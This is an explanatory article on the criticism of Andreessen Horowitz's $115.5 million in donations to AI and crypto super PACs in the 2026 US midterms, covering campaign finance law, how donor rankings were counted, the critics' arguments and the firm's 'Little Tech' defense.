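# "Buying elections": the criticism of Andreessen Horowitz's spending on the 2026 US midterms

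## The firm, its $115.5 million and the rules for super PACs

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with large holdings in artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the firm had given more than $115.5 million, making it the largest known donor in the US midterm elections. Critics such as the television host Joe Scarborough accused tech and crypto donors of "buying elections". The firm says it gives to support legislators of either party who want the United States to lead in technology.

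In the midterms on 3 November 2026, voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. The argument over a16z's role depends on what the firm stood to gain, what the law lets a donor do and what the $115.5 million consists of.

### What the firm invests in

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. Andreessen was already famous in the industry for co-creating Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founding Netscape. The firm now manages more than $100 billion, and Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* lists Meta, Lyft and Airbnb among the firm's investments.

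A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and profits if it can sell those stakes for much more. Most of the companies do poorly, so the return comes from the few that grow very large. A law that shuts a young industry out of a market, or imposes high costs on it early, can therefore hurt a venture fund more than an investor with a broad mix of mature companies.

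Andreessen Horowitz has clear financial exposure in crypto. Fortune (2024) put the firm's crypto arm at $7.6 billion and named Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, among its investments. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group hostile to the industry, also lists stakes in Solana and Uniswap. It notes that such deals often give investors early access to new tokens, and so a reason to want them on the market quickly. Regulators and Congress decide whether and how companies may sell tokens in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the securities markets, sued Coinbase but dropped the case under President Trump. A defeat could have shrunk Coinbase's business and reduced the value of the firm's stake.

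AI is a newer interest for Andreessen Horowitz. In January 2026 the firm raised more than $15 billion across five funds, some of it for AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters report that Latin Times cites. The AI rules that worry its founders come mostly from the states. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," Andreessen wrote on X in November 2025, in a post that the Revolving Door Project, another critical group, quotes. The reasoning is that a giant company can pay lawyers to follow fifty sets of rules, but a ten-person startup, like many in a16z's portfolio, can't. The industry would prefer preemption, meaning one federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

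None of this establishes the two founders' motives. Someone who has invested billions in crypto because he believes in it will want favorable rules both out of conviction and to protect his investment, and an outsider has no good way to separate the two.

### What a donor may give

Federal law treats a gift to a candidate very differently from a gift to a group that advertises on the candidate's behalf. In 2025–2026, an individual could give a candidate up to $3,500 per election. The primary and general election count separately, so the limit for the cycle was $7,000 (Inside Political Law, 2025). Corporations may not give to federal candidates at all. The limits on gifts to parties are higher, at $44,300 a year to a national party committee, plus $132,900 a year to each of its special accounts for conventions, legal costs and buildings.

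A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) states in a footnote that such committees "may accept unlimited contributions, including from corporations and labor organizations." Super PACs mostly buy advertising. The law calls this an independent expenditure, which means spending for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. For example, a super PAC can run unlimited ads praising a Senate candidate, but it can't clear the script with the candidate's staff first.

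So the same person may give a candidate $7,000 and give $25 million to a committee that runs ads for that candidate.

Super PACs must name their donors to the FEC. Certain nonprofits, known as 501(c)(4) groups after a section of the tax code, don't have to name theirs publicly. If one of them gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit's name but not the names of the nonprofit's donors. Election spending whose original donors stay hidden is called dark money. According to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*, the nonprofit One Nation gave almost $138 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, and Majority Forward gave $104 million to its Democratic counterpart. Both sums are similar in size to a16z's, but voters can't find out whose money it was. The $115.5 million is public because the firm and its founders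 gave it under their own names.

### The two rulings of 2010

Super PACs exist because of two court decisions made two months apart. Both build on *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on gifts to candidates and struck down limits on independent spending. The Court treated the two differently because money given to a politician can be payment for a favour, a narrow form of corruption known as quid pro quo.

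The nonprofit corporation Citizens United brought *Citizens United v. FEC* after making a film critical of Hillary Clinton, which it wanted to offer and advertise on television around the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their own treasury money for independent expenditures, and for broadcasts that named a candidate shortly before an election. The Supreme Court struck down both bans by five votes to four on 21 January 2010, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Constitutionality of Regulating Corporate Expenditures* explains.

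One of the two arguments for the bans that the majority addressed came from an earlier case, *Austin*, which had let governments limit corporate spending because great corporate wealth could distort an election. The majority overruled *Austin*, holding that First Amendment protection does not depend on a speaker's wealth or on whether the speaker is a corporation. It also said that the reasoning in *Austin* would have let Congress silence newspapers, most of which are corporations.

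On the other argument, corruption, the majority concluded that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption", according to the official summary published with *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) on Justia. It added that a speaker's influence over officials, or access to them, does not make those officials corrupt. The Court kept the disclosure rules.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented on this point. He thought corruption covered more than bribes and bought votes, and foresaw that wealthy interests could get their way by threatening politicians with extensive hostile advertising.

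The second case was brought by SpeechNow.org, a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures. The law capped what each of them could give to the group at $5,000 a year. A district court had refused to suspend the cap, citing the big outside groups of the 2004 election, many of which had close ties to the parties. It found such "nominally independent" organisations well placed to act as conduits for corruption. On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way. It reasoned that *Citizens United* had established that independent expenditures cannot corrupt, so gifts to a group that made only such expenditures could not corrupt either, and the government had no good reason to limit them. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the judges left the limits on direct gifts to candidates alone and upheld the duty to register and report.

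The whole argument depends on the first premise. Democracy 21's *Meet the Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into the Midterms*, a short polemic from a group that campaigns for tighter rules, calls that premise an "absurd pretense". The appeals court, though, had to follow the Supreme Court's answer, regardless of what the district court had concluded about 2004.

Even before 2010, *Buckley* allowed a rich individual to spend without limit on independent advertising. Marc Andreessen could have bought $25 million of television time in 2008. The two 2010 rulings allowed donors to pool such sums in a professionally run committee, and allowed companies to contribute. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, needed both changes. It gets most of its money from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and a16z.

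### Where the $115.5 million went

Four recipients account for nearly all of the total in the Times count.

| Recipient | Amount | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million | Super PAC network for light AI regulation |
| Fairshake | $47.5 million | Super PAC network of the crypto industry |
| MAGA Inc. | $12 million | President Trump's super PAC |
| Republican National Committee | about $0.9 million | The party's national organisation |
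| Everything else | about $5 million | Other super PACs, party committees, candidates |

The AI money came from the founders personally. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported a first $12.5 million from each of them in January, and filings in April disclosed another $25 million from the pair. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists four contributions worth $50 million under individual donations and warns that these are not gifts from the company. Fortune (2025) described the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025 as a $100 million effort, with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, as the other big backer. The group was modeled on Fairshake and planned to help friendly candidates of both parties, in state and federal races, and to oppose those it saw as holding the industry back.

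The firm's crypto donations started earlier. It had given Fairshake $47 million by May 2024 for that year's elections. On 6 November 2024, the day after the presidential election, it put more than $23 million into the industry's super PACs. Protos' *Andreessen Horowitz is already spending big on the 2026 midterms* quotes the firm's announcement that this money was for Fairshake and its affiliates for the 2026 midterms. The firm therefore gave about half of the Fairshake figure in the table two years before the vote.

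Andreessen's reported gift of about $900,000 to the Republican National Committee is small next to the others, but it is effectively the legal limit. A donor who gave the maximum to the committee's main account and to all three special accounts in both 2025 and 2026 would have given $886,000.

The remaining $5 million or so is harder to trace. Follow the Crypto, a tracker that uses FEC records, itemised donations from the firm's people as of April 2026. The largest outside the four big recipients is $1.75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC that One Nation also funds. The two parties' campaign committees come next: about $480,000 went to the Senate Republicans' committee, $189,000 to the Senate Democrats' and $168,000 to the House Republicans'. The Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC for House Republicans, received $150,000. Many smaller gifts went to individual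 politicians of both parties and to the small committees they run.

The tracker lists $21,000 for Lisa McClain, a House Republican, made up of the $7,000 maximum from each of Andreessen, Horowitz and Chris Dixon, who runs the crypto arm. It also lists $21,000 for Katherine Clark, a Democratic leader in the House, including $7,000 each from Horowitz and Dixon. The entries outside the four big recipients total roughly $5 million, close to the gap in the Times count. The match is partly luck, since the tracker includes other partners and staff whom the Times may have left out, but it still makes another large gift in the remainder unlikely.

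### What the Times counted, and how

Rankings of donors depend on choices that rarely make it into the headline, and for a16z three of them matter a good deal.

The Times treated the firm and its two founders as one donor, and neither the firm nor either founder would have come first otherwise. Without the $50 million that the founders gave to Leading the Future, the firm's total would be at most about $65 million, well short of the next three names on the list. The grouping still seems fair, because the two men run the firm, the gifts follow its investments, and the Times grouped other donors in the same way, such as married couples and companies with their leaders. Without grouping, Elon Musk's total would also look smaller. *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) reports that FEC records had only about $110 million under his own name by mid-October,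 with most of the rest under a trust and several companies.

The starting date affects a16z's rank among donors. The official cycle began on 6 November 2024, the day of the $23 million gift. Had the Times counted from 1 January 2025, as it later did for one of its Musk totals, a16z's total in May would have been about $92 million, behind George Soros's $102.9 million. Soros's total would also be lower, however, if some of his money dates from those last weeks of 2024.

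The finding that spending "nearly doubled" from the previous cycle also depends on where the $23 million is counted. Coinlive, relaying the Times, gives about $63 million for 2024. If the $23 million is added to that cycle instead of the midterms, the totals are roughly $86 million for 2024 and $92 million for 2026, so spending hardly grew. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that favours stricter rules, seems to have counted in a similar way, since it reports that the founders gave $70 million to crypto super PACs in the 2024 cycle, which is the sum of $47 million and $23 million. The Times had good reason to count the money in 2026, because the firm earmarked it for that cycle.

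The $115.5 million is what the firm and its founders gave to committees, not what those committees had spent on races by May, or even by November. *Tech Influence Watch*, Molly White's public tracker of crypto and AI money, has separate totals for what donors give, what PACs raise and what PACs spend. White warns that adding them together would count the same dollars more than once. The gap between giving and spending can be large. Crypto PACs spent a little over $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had for the midterms, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. Because each committee pools its money, nobody can say how much of a16z's share went on advertisements and how much is still in the bank for 2028.

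The count also includes only gifts disclosed to the FEC. It leaves out gifts to state committees that don't report to the agency, and it would miss any gift to a dark money nonprofit. The word "known" in "largest known donor" reflects these gaps, which apply to every other donor on the list too.

### How long the first place lasted

The firm led for about as long as Musk held back.

| Donor | May 2026 | Late August | 21 October |
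|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and founders | $115.5 million | $115.3 million | over $113 million |
| George Soros | $102.9 million | $103.7 million | at least $102 million |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $90.5 million | over $365 million |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $93.8 million | $109 million |

The figures in the first two columns come from the Times. The August list is still available in a repost, RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026), and counts Soros together with his son Alex. The October figures come from AFP, which used the Times's method. Soros is the best-known Democratic donor, and Yass is a hedge fund investor who gives mostly to Republicans.

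The top row barely changes because the firm and its founders had made almost all of their disclosed federal gifts by the spring. The slight decline after that probably reflects corrections or differences in counting. Musk gave $278 million after 1 July alone. According to AFP's figures, a16z had fallen to fourth by late October, behind Musk, One Nation and the Republican couple Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein.

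OpenSecrets, Al Jazeera and the Times all put Musk's final total at around $445 million, based on federal records. *'I've done enough': Musk's midterm donations hit a record $474M* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Times also published a broader total of $474 million, which includes state records and filings with the tax authorities. Both totals are probably too low, because federal filings before the election ran only to 14 October. On the last Times list before the vote, published in Spanish as *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026* (Zdun and Schleifer, 2026), the Uihleins came second with $150 million, about a third of Musk's total. So a16z's total on that list was under $150 million, and the AFP figure from a week or two earlier suggests that it was still close to $113 million.

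The claim that Andreessen Horowitz was the biggest donor of the 2026 midterms was therefore true in May and at the end of August, but wrong by election day. Giving early had a practical value that a final ranking doesn't reflect. Leading the Future had more than $51 million on hand in mid-April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026), with many of the year's primaries still to come. Far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election, and a few million dollars of advertising has more effect there than in October, when channels are already full of political ads.

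## What the critics said

Most of the criticism of Andreessen Horowitz's donations appeared in the month after the Times published its count on 13 May 2026. A television host made the accusation of "buying elections" a week after the count was published. John O'Farrell, a former partner at the firm, made the fullest argument on 11 June.

### The "Morning Joe" segment

Joe Scarborough, a former Republican congressman, co-hosts "Morning Joe", a politics programme on the cable channel MS NOW. On 20 May he was discussing the previous day's primaries in Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Alabama.

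According to TheWrap's *'Morning Joe' Warns America's New 'Political Infrastructure' Is AI Tech Bros* (2026), Scarborough discussed the outside groups that had paid for advertising in the night's races and the "tech bros" behind them, who he said had moved to the "MAGA right". He called Andreessen Horowitz "the largest contributors in American politics" and said that "they're piling all their money toward MAGA candidates right now." He described Alabama's Senate primary as a contest between "three unknowns" and said the candidate who came out ahead had "crypto bros dumping millions and millions of dollars" into the race. "This is the new political infrastructure," he said, in which AI investors, tech monopolists and "crypto kings" were buying elections, and "they did it last night quietly."

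Scarborough seems to have combined the Times ranking, by then a week old, with the overnight results, but the two were less closely connected than he implied. Bloomberg Government's *Massie's Kentucky Loss Extends Trump Purge of Republican Critics* (2026) reports that Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky had just lost the most expensive House primary in American history, 55–45, to a challenger whom President Trump had picked. The outside money against Massie came largely from pro-Israel groups, which spent nearly $8 million, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Scarborough's example of crypto money was Alabama.

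His remarks contain four claims, and each needs different evidence.

He was nearly right that the firm was the largest contributor to "American politics". The Times had ranked only known donors to the midterms, and Elon Musk had overtaken the firm by October.

Scarborough's claim that all the money was going to MAGA candidates is wrong as stated. Trump's super PAC and the Republican National Committee together received about $13 million, or 11 percent of the total. Most of the rest went to Fairshake and Leading the Future, which support candidates of both parties. A weaker version of his claim could still be true if those two networks spent the money mainly to help Trump's allies.

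On Alabama, Scarborough asked who had come out ahead and answered by describing the crypto money. This implied that the money had caused the result, though he never quite said so. Testing that claim would require knowing how the leading candidate, Representative Barry Moore, would have done without the ads, and Moore also had Trump's endorsement. The description "three unknowns" matters because advertising has the most effect when voters know little about the candidates, but it was an odd way to describe a field that included a sitting congressman and the state's attorney general, Steve Marshall.

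"New political infrastructure" is the vaguest of the four. At a minimum, it should mean something that outlasts one election, such as organisations with their own staff, cash reserves and methods they can reuse. To count as new, it should also differ from what parties and older industries have done.

### The press in May

Mother Jones made the case about Alabama on 14 May, six days before Scarborough did, in *How Crypto Billionaires Are Trying to Buy a Senate Seat in Alabama* (2026). The article starts with what a Senate seat can cost. In 2022 the investor Peter Thiel spent $15 million on independent expenditures for JD Vance, his former employee, who won a Senate seat in Ohio. Thiel's fortune has since grown by about $12 million a day, so $15 million is little more than one day's gains. Fairshake's Republican arm, Defend American Jobs, had spent even less in Alabama, a little over $5 million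 in February on ads for Barry Moore.

The article also says that the ads can affect other candidates whether or not Moore wins, because anyone who runs for Congress can see them and work out what might happen to them if they cross the crypto companies. Rick Claypool, research director of the watchdog group Public Citizen, had written about the 2024 elections that no industry had so openly used its money "as a looming threat (or reward) to discipline lawmakers".

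The Mother Jones article probably overstates the firm's gifts to Fairshake since the 2024 election. It puts them at roughly $90–100 million, about twice the $47.5 million in the Times count. The higher figure fits only if it includes the firm's gifts for the 2024 elections.

Five months before the ranking came out, the blogger Scott Alexander had put the worry about buying elections in its boldest form. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, from December 2025, asked why industries with so much at stake in Washington spend so little on elections, and whether a billionaire who spent a large share of his fortune could take over everything. Alexander reported, from talks with Silicon Valley political consultants, that Andreessen had tried this in 2024 and "it basically worked". This is weak evidence, because consultants who make their living from political spending have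 an interest in believing that it works.

Another complaint, implied by Scarborough's word "quietly", is that Fairshake and Leading the Future work in primaries through affiliates with bland names. The Intercept's *Who's Spending in Your Congressional Election?* (2026) had set this out on 18 May. Fairshake passes money to Defend American Jobs for Republican races and to Protect Progress for Democratic ones. Leading the Future does the same with American Mission and Think Big. Voters see the affiliates' names, which don't reveal that the same group supports both parties. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, said that Republican voters would be less likely to trust a message from a group that also supports Democrats, and vice versa.

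The split also suits donors who want to help only one party. Ron Conway, a Democratic investor, gave to Protect Progress in 2024, then broke with the network over its support for Bernie Moreno, the Republican who unseated Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

Ports thought the affiliates were misleading, but perhaps less deceptive than "pop-up" super PACs, which appear so late in a campaign that they need not name their donors until after the vote. The Intercept traced several of these in Illinois to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Fairshake's donors, by contrast, are on file with the FEC, and a voter who looks up Defend American Jobs can find the link to Andreessen Horowitz in two steps, though few will. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, blurred the difference on 22 May when it reported that corporate interests were setting up pop-up super PACs against critics of Big Tech. The Intercept had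 written four days earlier that the crypto and AI groups were using party affiliates instead.

The Intercept applied the same standard to the opposing network, Public First, which Anthropic and others fund to support stronger AI safeguards. Public First also has separate arms for the two parties. Its Democratic arm spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in a North Carolina primary, where she beat Nida Allam by 49.2 percent to 48.2. Allam, who had supported a moratorium on building AI data centres, accused the network of splitting itself up to confuse people. Public First's donors are harder to trace than Fairshake's. Anthropic disclosed its gift, but the nonprofit at the centre of the network doesn't intend to name its other donors. A spokesperson said the groups make every disclosure the law requires.

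In *Crypto and AI-Funded Super PACs Are Metastasizing*, published in The Nation on 21 May, David Moore (2026) counted more than $321 million in 14 super PACs funded by the two industries. The gifts from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders to Fairshake and Leading the Future equal about 30 percent of that total. At the end of March, Fairshake had $170.4 million in the bank, slightly more than the Republicans' Senate Leadership Fund. In the previous midterms, the four biggest outside spenders were all super PACs tied to the parties' leaders in Congress. These figures support Scarborough's argument about infrastructure much better than his Alabama example did.

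David Moore also suggested that the money could influence Congress even if no winning candidate felt grateful for it. Party leaders in Congress want to protect their members from attack, so they can't ignore what a group with $170 million wants, even if it has not yet spent anything against those members.

Axios reported on 29 May that eight of the 12 biggest outside spenders in House primaries had links to crypto, AI or pro-Israel groups. Protect Progress spent the most, $15.8 million across nearly a dozen Democratic primaries. Almost $5 million of that went toward trying to replace Al Green, a long-serving Texas Democrat, with Christian Menefee, a first-term Democrat. Axios wrote that spending on this scale can end careers. The report also counts against Scarborough's second claim, since the biggest outside spender was a crypto group that backs Democrats.

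Other critics asked what the donors expected in return. In The Intercept's podcast episode *AIPAC, AI, Crypto, and Gambling Are Hiding Their Big Election Spends* (2026), recorded the morning of Scarborough's segment, the reporter Matt Sledge said that these industries had learned to run ads on unrelated subjects and get their friends elected, and that the winners would remember who had paid. Morrow and Mascorro responded directly to the $115.5 million in a video for the progressive outlet More Perfect Union. Since Andreessen is an investor, they proposed to judge his political spending as an investment and asked what return he hoped for.

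### The Rogan interview, and critics on the right

Journalists and campaign groups commented more on the ranking than politicians did. The best-known political reactions from that week were about something else.

On Joe Rogan's podcast on 19 May, Andreessen imagined a programmer in charge of thousands of AI bots and argued that this would be better than managing people. He said that a human designer who has to redo two weeks of work gets annoyed, while a bot apologises and tries again, is never drunk or sick, and "never files HR complaints". He meant this partly as good news for workers, who would gain a "universal basic superpower". *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), the firm's own summary of the interview, presents AI more as an aid to human thinking than as a replacement for people.

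Common Dreams covered both these remarks and the $115 million in an article on 21 May, which suggested that Andreessen was trying to spread his attitude towards workers to the whole country. It quoted Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, who said that Washington should "tax agentic AI more than workers". It also quoted James Lindsay, a conservative commentator, who said he was "really sick of anti-human tech weirdos leading anything." A quick reader could take both men for critics of the spending, but they were responding to the interview, and neither mentioned the donations in the quoted remarks.

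The complaint about Andreessen's remarks is separate from the complaint about the size of his donation. Someone could find the remarks contemptuous and still think he has every right to give money to a super PAC, or share his hopes for AI and still object to any donor giving $50 million. Common Dreams linked the two with the idea that a man with these views shouldn't have so much influence, but that objection is to Andreessen himself and wouldn't apply to a donor with kinder opinions who gave the same amount.

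Politicians who objected to the money tended to criticize super PACs in general, as Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren did when they called for party rules.

Clark (2026) criticized the spending itself in *Why are crypto PACs spending millions on Barry Moore?*, published on 12 June by Yellowhammer News, a local site in Alabama. She argued to the state's Republican voters that nobody spends millions expecting nothing. They were about to choose between two Republicans in a runoff, so they couldn't decide by party loyalty. Her question could also appeal to people well beyond Alabama. *The midterm billionaire war as America's oligarchs pick sides* (Mesa, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 61 percent of Americans, and 55 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024, thought billionaires had too much influence.

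### A former partner's objection

John O'Farrell was the first general partner, or senior investor, whom Andreessen and Horowitz hired. In *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, which The New York Times published on 11 June, O'Farrell (2026) writes as a believer in the technology industry. He came from Ireland in 1984 to study business at Stanford and later helped lead three start-ups. The internet, the iPhone and cloud computing each convinced him that newcomers could win on their merits, in an industry that welcomed open competition and debate. He thinks some of his friends and former partners are now trying to prevent a debate.

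He wants a debate about how to govern AI. In his view, AI could make the economy far more productive while automating the work of millions, and could speed up both a cure for cancer and new biological dangers. It could also concentrate economic power to an extreme degree. Unions, child safety advocates, civil rights groups, economists and some AI companies have started to discuss how to share the benefits and address people's fears, but he thinks the country lacks legislators informed and independent enough to turn that discussion into lasting policy. He objects to the spending partly because he believes it punishes politicians for working on AI when the country needs more of them to do so.

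O'Farrell traces the method to the crypto industry, which in his account escaped regulation by spending tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to defeat its critics and elect its friends. He believes that Leading the Future, which had raised over $125 million, uses the same method "to intimidate politicians" who engage too aggressively with AI policy. His main example is Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-sponsored an AI law and was running for Congress. The network had run $6 million of ads against him. O'Farrell sums up the message to everyone else as "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too."

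His criticism depends heavily on his observation that these ads hardly mentioned AI. A group that wanted to persuade voters that Bores had the wrong policy would have to talk about the policy. Ads about other things might defeat him but can't win that argument, and other politicians are the people most likely to understand why the ads ran. A more ordinary explanation is that campaigns advertise on whatever moves votes, and few people choose a member of Congress for their position on AI rules. Both explanations may be true, since an ad that a consultant picked because it polled well can still frighten other legislators.

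O'Farrell's years at the firm give his criticism weight, though he reveals no inside information. He describes no private conversation about the donations, and he presents the claim that they were meant to intimidate as his own view. He also discloses that people who want to expose the AI lobby's spending had approached him, and that he might give them money.

O'Farrell also opposes spending by the other side, unlike critics who mainly dislike what Andreessen Horowitz wants. Public First had put more than $3 million into supporting Bores. O'Farrell says he understands the impulse but doesn't support it, because "huge political spending is toxic to our democracy" and won't produce thoughtful AI policy. His position is consistent, but if Public First had stayed out while Leading the Future continued, Bores would have faced the same attacks with less help, and the threat to other legislators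 would have been greater.

O'Farrell's partial answer is that voters will deal with the spending. He predicted that the industry's effort would fail because it misread the public mood, and that the backlash would grow once people learned that a few billionaires were spending nine figures. There were already signs of that mood. A Gallup survey in May found that 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, according to Semafor's *AI assumes larger role in US elections*.

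The forecast was fairly accurate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. After the vote, White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, concluded that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. Those candidates may have lost for other reasons, so their defeats don't show that voters were punishing them for the money.

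He also warned that candidates who "accept" the industry's spending might look beholden to the industry. "Accept" is slightly inaccurate, because candidates cannot refuse an independent expenditure. They can at most disown the ads, which keep running anyway.

O'Farrell grants that the donors have reason to fear bad regulation, which could hobble the technology, and that politicians have made ill-informed attempts to regulate tech before. He would rather the industry spent its hundreds of millions on university courses about AI for politicians, regulators and the public, on experiments with AI in health care, schools and local government, and on an all-out attempt to use AI to cure cancer. He also suggests policy institutes to work on job losses and safety, and support for international cooperation on AI risk.

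A company that pays for a legislator's education in AI, or for the institute that drafts a law, also gains influence over policy, perhaps more effectively than it would through an attack ad. O'Farrell sees this danger and insists on "genuine, rigorous learning" instead of promotion, but he doesn't say who would ensure that. Still, the courses and institutes would at least be about AI, and people who disagreed could respond to them.

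### Three meanings of "buying"

The critics all talk of buying, but they mean at least three different things by it.

Scarborough's Alabama example is about deciding who wins. Money buys an election in this sense if a different candidate would have won without it. The relevant evidence is polls, vote margins and the timing of the ads, and a poor record in close races counts heavily against the charge.

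Sledge, Clark and the More Perfect Union video focus mainly on what the winners do in office. A donor can benefit from supporting a candidate who was going to win anyway, if the candidate is grateful or wants the same help next time. The evidence for this kind of influence is in votes and bills more than in election results, but it is hard to interpret because donors tend to pick politicians who already agree with them. A senator who votes for a crypto bill after crypto groups spent $5 million on the race might have voted that way regardless.

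O'Farrell and Claypool are more worried about what candidates dare to say. The money can make politicians more cautious even if no super PAC has ever supported or attacked them, because they have seen what happened to someone else. A network doesn't have to win every race to be frightening, because most politicians would rather avoid a $5 million attack than survive one. The threat is stronger if the donors spend in both parties, since a Democrat in a safe seat has far more to fear from a group that will fund a primary rival than from one that only helps Republicans. Scarborough's complaint that all the money went to MAGA candidates is therefore hard to reconcile with this criticism.

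This third meaning gives the critics their best case. None of them sets it out step by step, but their arguments fit together like this:

1. A few donors with large investments in AI and crypto can put millions of dollars into any congressional race, in either party.
2. They use some of that money against politicians who want strict rules for those industries, often in ads about other subjects.
3. Other politicians notice. Calling for strict rules now brings a risk of expensive attacks, and keeping quiet brings almost none.
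4. Some of them therefore keep quiet or soften their position.
5. What politicians are willing to say about a law should not depend on who can afford to threaten them.
6. **So** the spending damages democratic debate about AI and crypto, even if it rarely decides an election.

The first two premises rest mostly on public filings and the ads themselves. The fifth sounds hard to deny, but a donor could reply that "threaten" is a loaded word for campaigning against people you disagree with, which unions and gun owners do too. The critics would then have to explain how this spending is different, probably by pointing to the amount and to ads that hide what the fight is about.

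The evidence is weakest for the fourth premise, partly because there is no record of speeches that nobody gave. The best example from May is Sherrod Brown. Fairshake spent about $40 million to help defeat him in 2024, and when he ran for the Senate again in 2026, The Intercept noted that he was saying noticeably less against crypto. This fits the argument, but it is only one case, and Brown may have decided that Ohio voters cared more about other things.

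The third premise assumes that the attacks hurt their targets. On 22 June, the day before New York's primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that crypto's methods don't work for AI and that Bores had gained support after Leading the Future attacked him. If other politicians came to the same view, they would see an attack from an AI super PAC more as free publicity than as a reason to keep quiet.

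## How Andreessen Horowitz and its allies defend the spending

Andreessen Horowitz explained its political giving in two essays on its website, in December 2023 and July 2024, before anyone ranked it first among midterm donors. The firm doesn't appear to have published an answer to the Times count, to Scarborough or to O'Farrell. Engadget's article on the ranking and TheWrap's on the "Morning Joe" segment include no reply from the firm. The best sources for its case are therefore the two essays, its policy staff's writing on AI law and what the leaders of Leading the Future told reporters during the campaign.

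### One-issue voters

Horowitz (2023) announced in a short post, *Politics and the Future*, that the firm would start supporting political candidates. He argued that internet regulation in the 1990s protected consumers while the industry grew, but that misguided regulation killed nuclear power and made climate change worse. Since regulation can help or harm, the firm would help politicians who get it right. "We are non-partisan, one issue voters," he wrote. The firm would support anyone who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

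Horowitz wanted AI to obey the law, but he didn't want the government to regulate the mathematics, the amount of computing power or the research methods. He also wanted clear crypto regulation to get rid of "bad actors". He said "every penny" the firm gave would go to supporting like-minded candidates or opposing those hostile to technology.

Even if the firm has been as non-partisan as he promised, one-issue giving has a downside for everyone else. A senator who wins with the help of crypto money also votes on abortion, immigration and taxes. In July 2024 the founders endorsed Donald Trump and said that the future of their business was at stake (Hetzner, 2024, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*). Andreessen conceded on their podcast that most voters would consider the pair's complaints about President Biden "subsidiary". Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge, in an article copied on Bored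 Reading, objected that the founders were trading away other people's liberties for crypto, AI and their preferred tax policy.

Andreessen's concession is good evidence that the two men base their decisions on one issue. It also makes Lopatto's objection harder to dismiss. The founders could correctly reply that gun owners and environmentalists do the same, but those groups usually have many members who share the concern.

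Dave Karpf, who teaches digital politics at George Washington University, replied to Horowitz within a week. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, Karpf (2023) called the announcement a new coat of paint on the most common kind of corporate behaviour, giving money to candidates who help your investments. He challenged readers to name a corporate PAC that does otherwise. His argument works well against Horowitz's grand language, but it partly helps the firm defend its spending, because if every company does this, a16z is unusual only in how much it spends.

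### Who speaks for "Little Tech"

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named the cause in their July 2024 essay, *The Little Tech Agenda*. They use "Little Tech" to mean startups, as opposed to large incumbents, and call bad government policy "the #1 threat" to startups.

The founders argue that American prosperity and military power depend on new technology, and that startups are at the forefront of it. In their account, a startup that succeeds becomes an incumbent and tries to protect its position through regulatory capture, getting the government to adopt rules that newcomers can't afford to meet. They blame this for slow productivity growth and the rising price of housing, health care and education. They say big companies get their way partly because startups, unlike them, "do not show up in Washington D.C." The firm would therefore support Little Tech's friends, oppose its enemies and work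 "in good faith" with politicians in between.

A good argument for the spending is that startups need someone else to speak for them. A company that hasn't been founded yet can't hire a lobbyist, and one with ten employees has better uses for its money. A venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of startups is one of the few organisations with both the money and a reason to do it.

The founders use "little" to describe startups, not their own firm, so the fact that the firm manages about $100 billion doesn't make the term wrong. The important questions are whether the firm wants the same things as the companies it claims to represent, and whether those things are good for anyone else.

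In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, Karpf (2024) calls the agenda "just a VC wish list". The founders' list of grievances gives him some support. They complain that regulators stop big companies from buying startups, although each purchase makes an incumbent bigger. Investors like these deals because they get paid. The firm could answer that few people would fund startups if they couldn't be sold, so startups benefit too. That seems right, but it leaves out customers, who may end up with fewer companies to choose from. On this issue, the interests of "Little Tech" conflict with competition, and the firm sides with the sellers.

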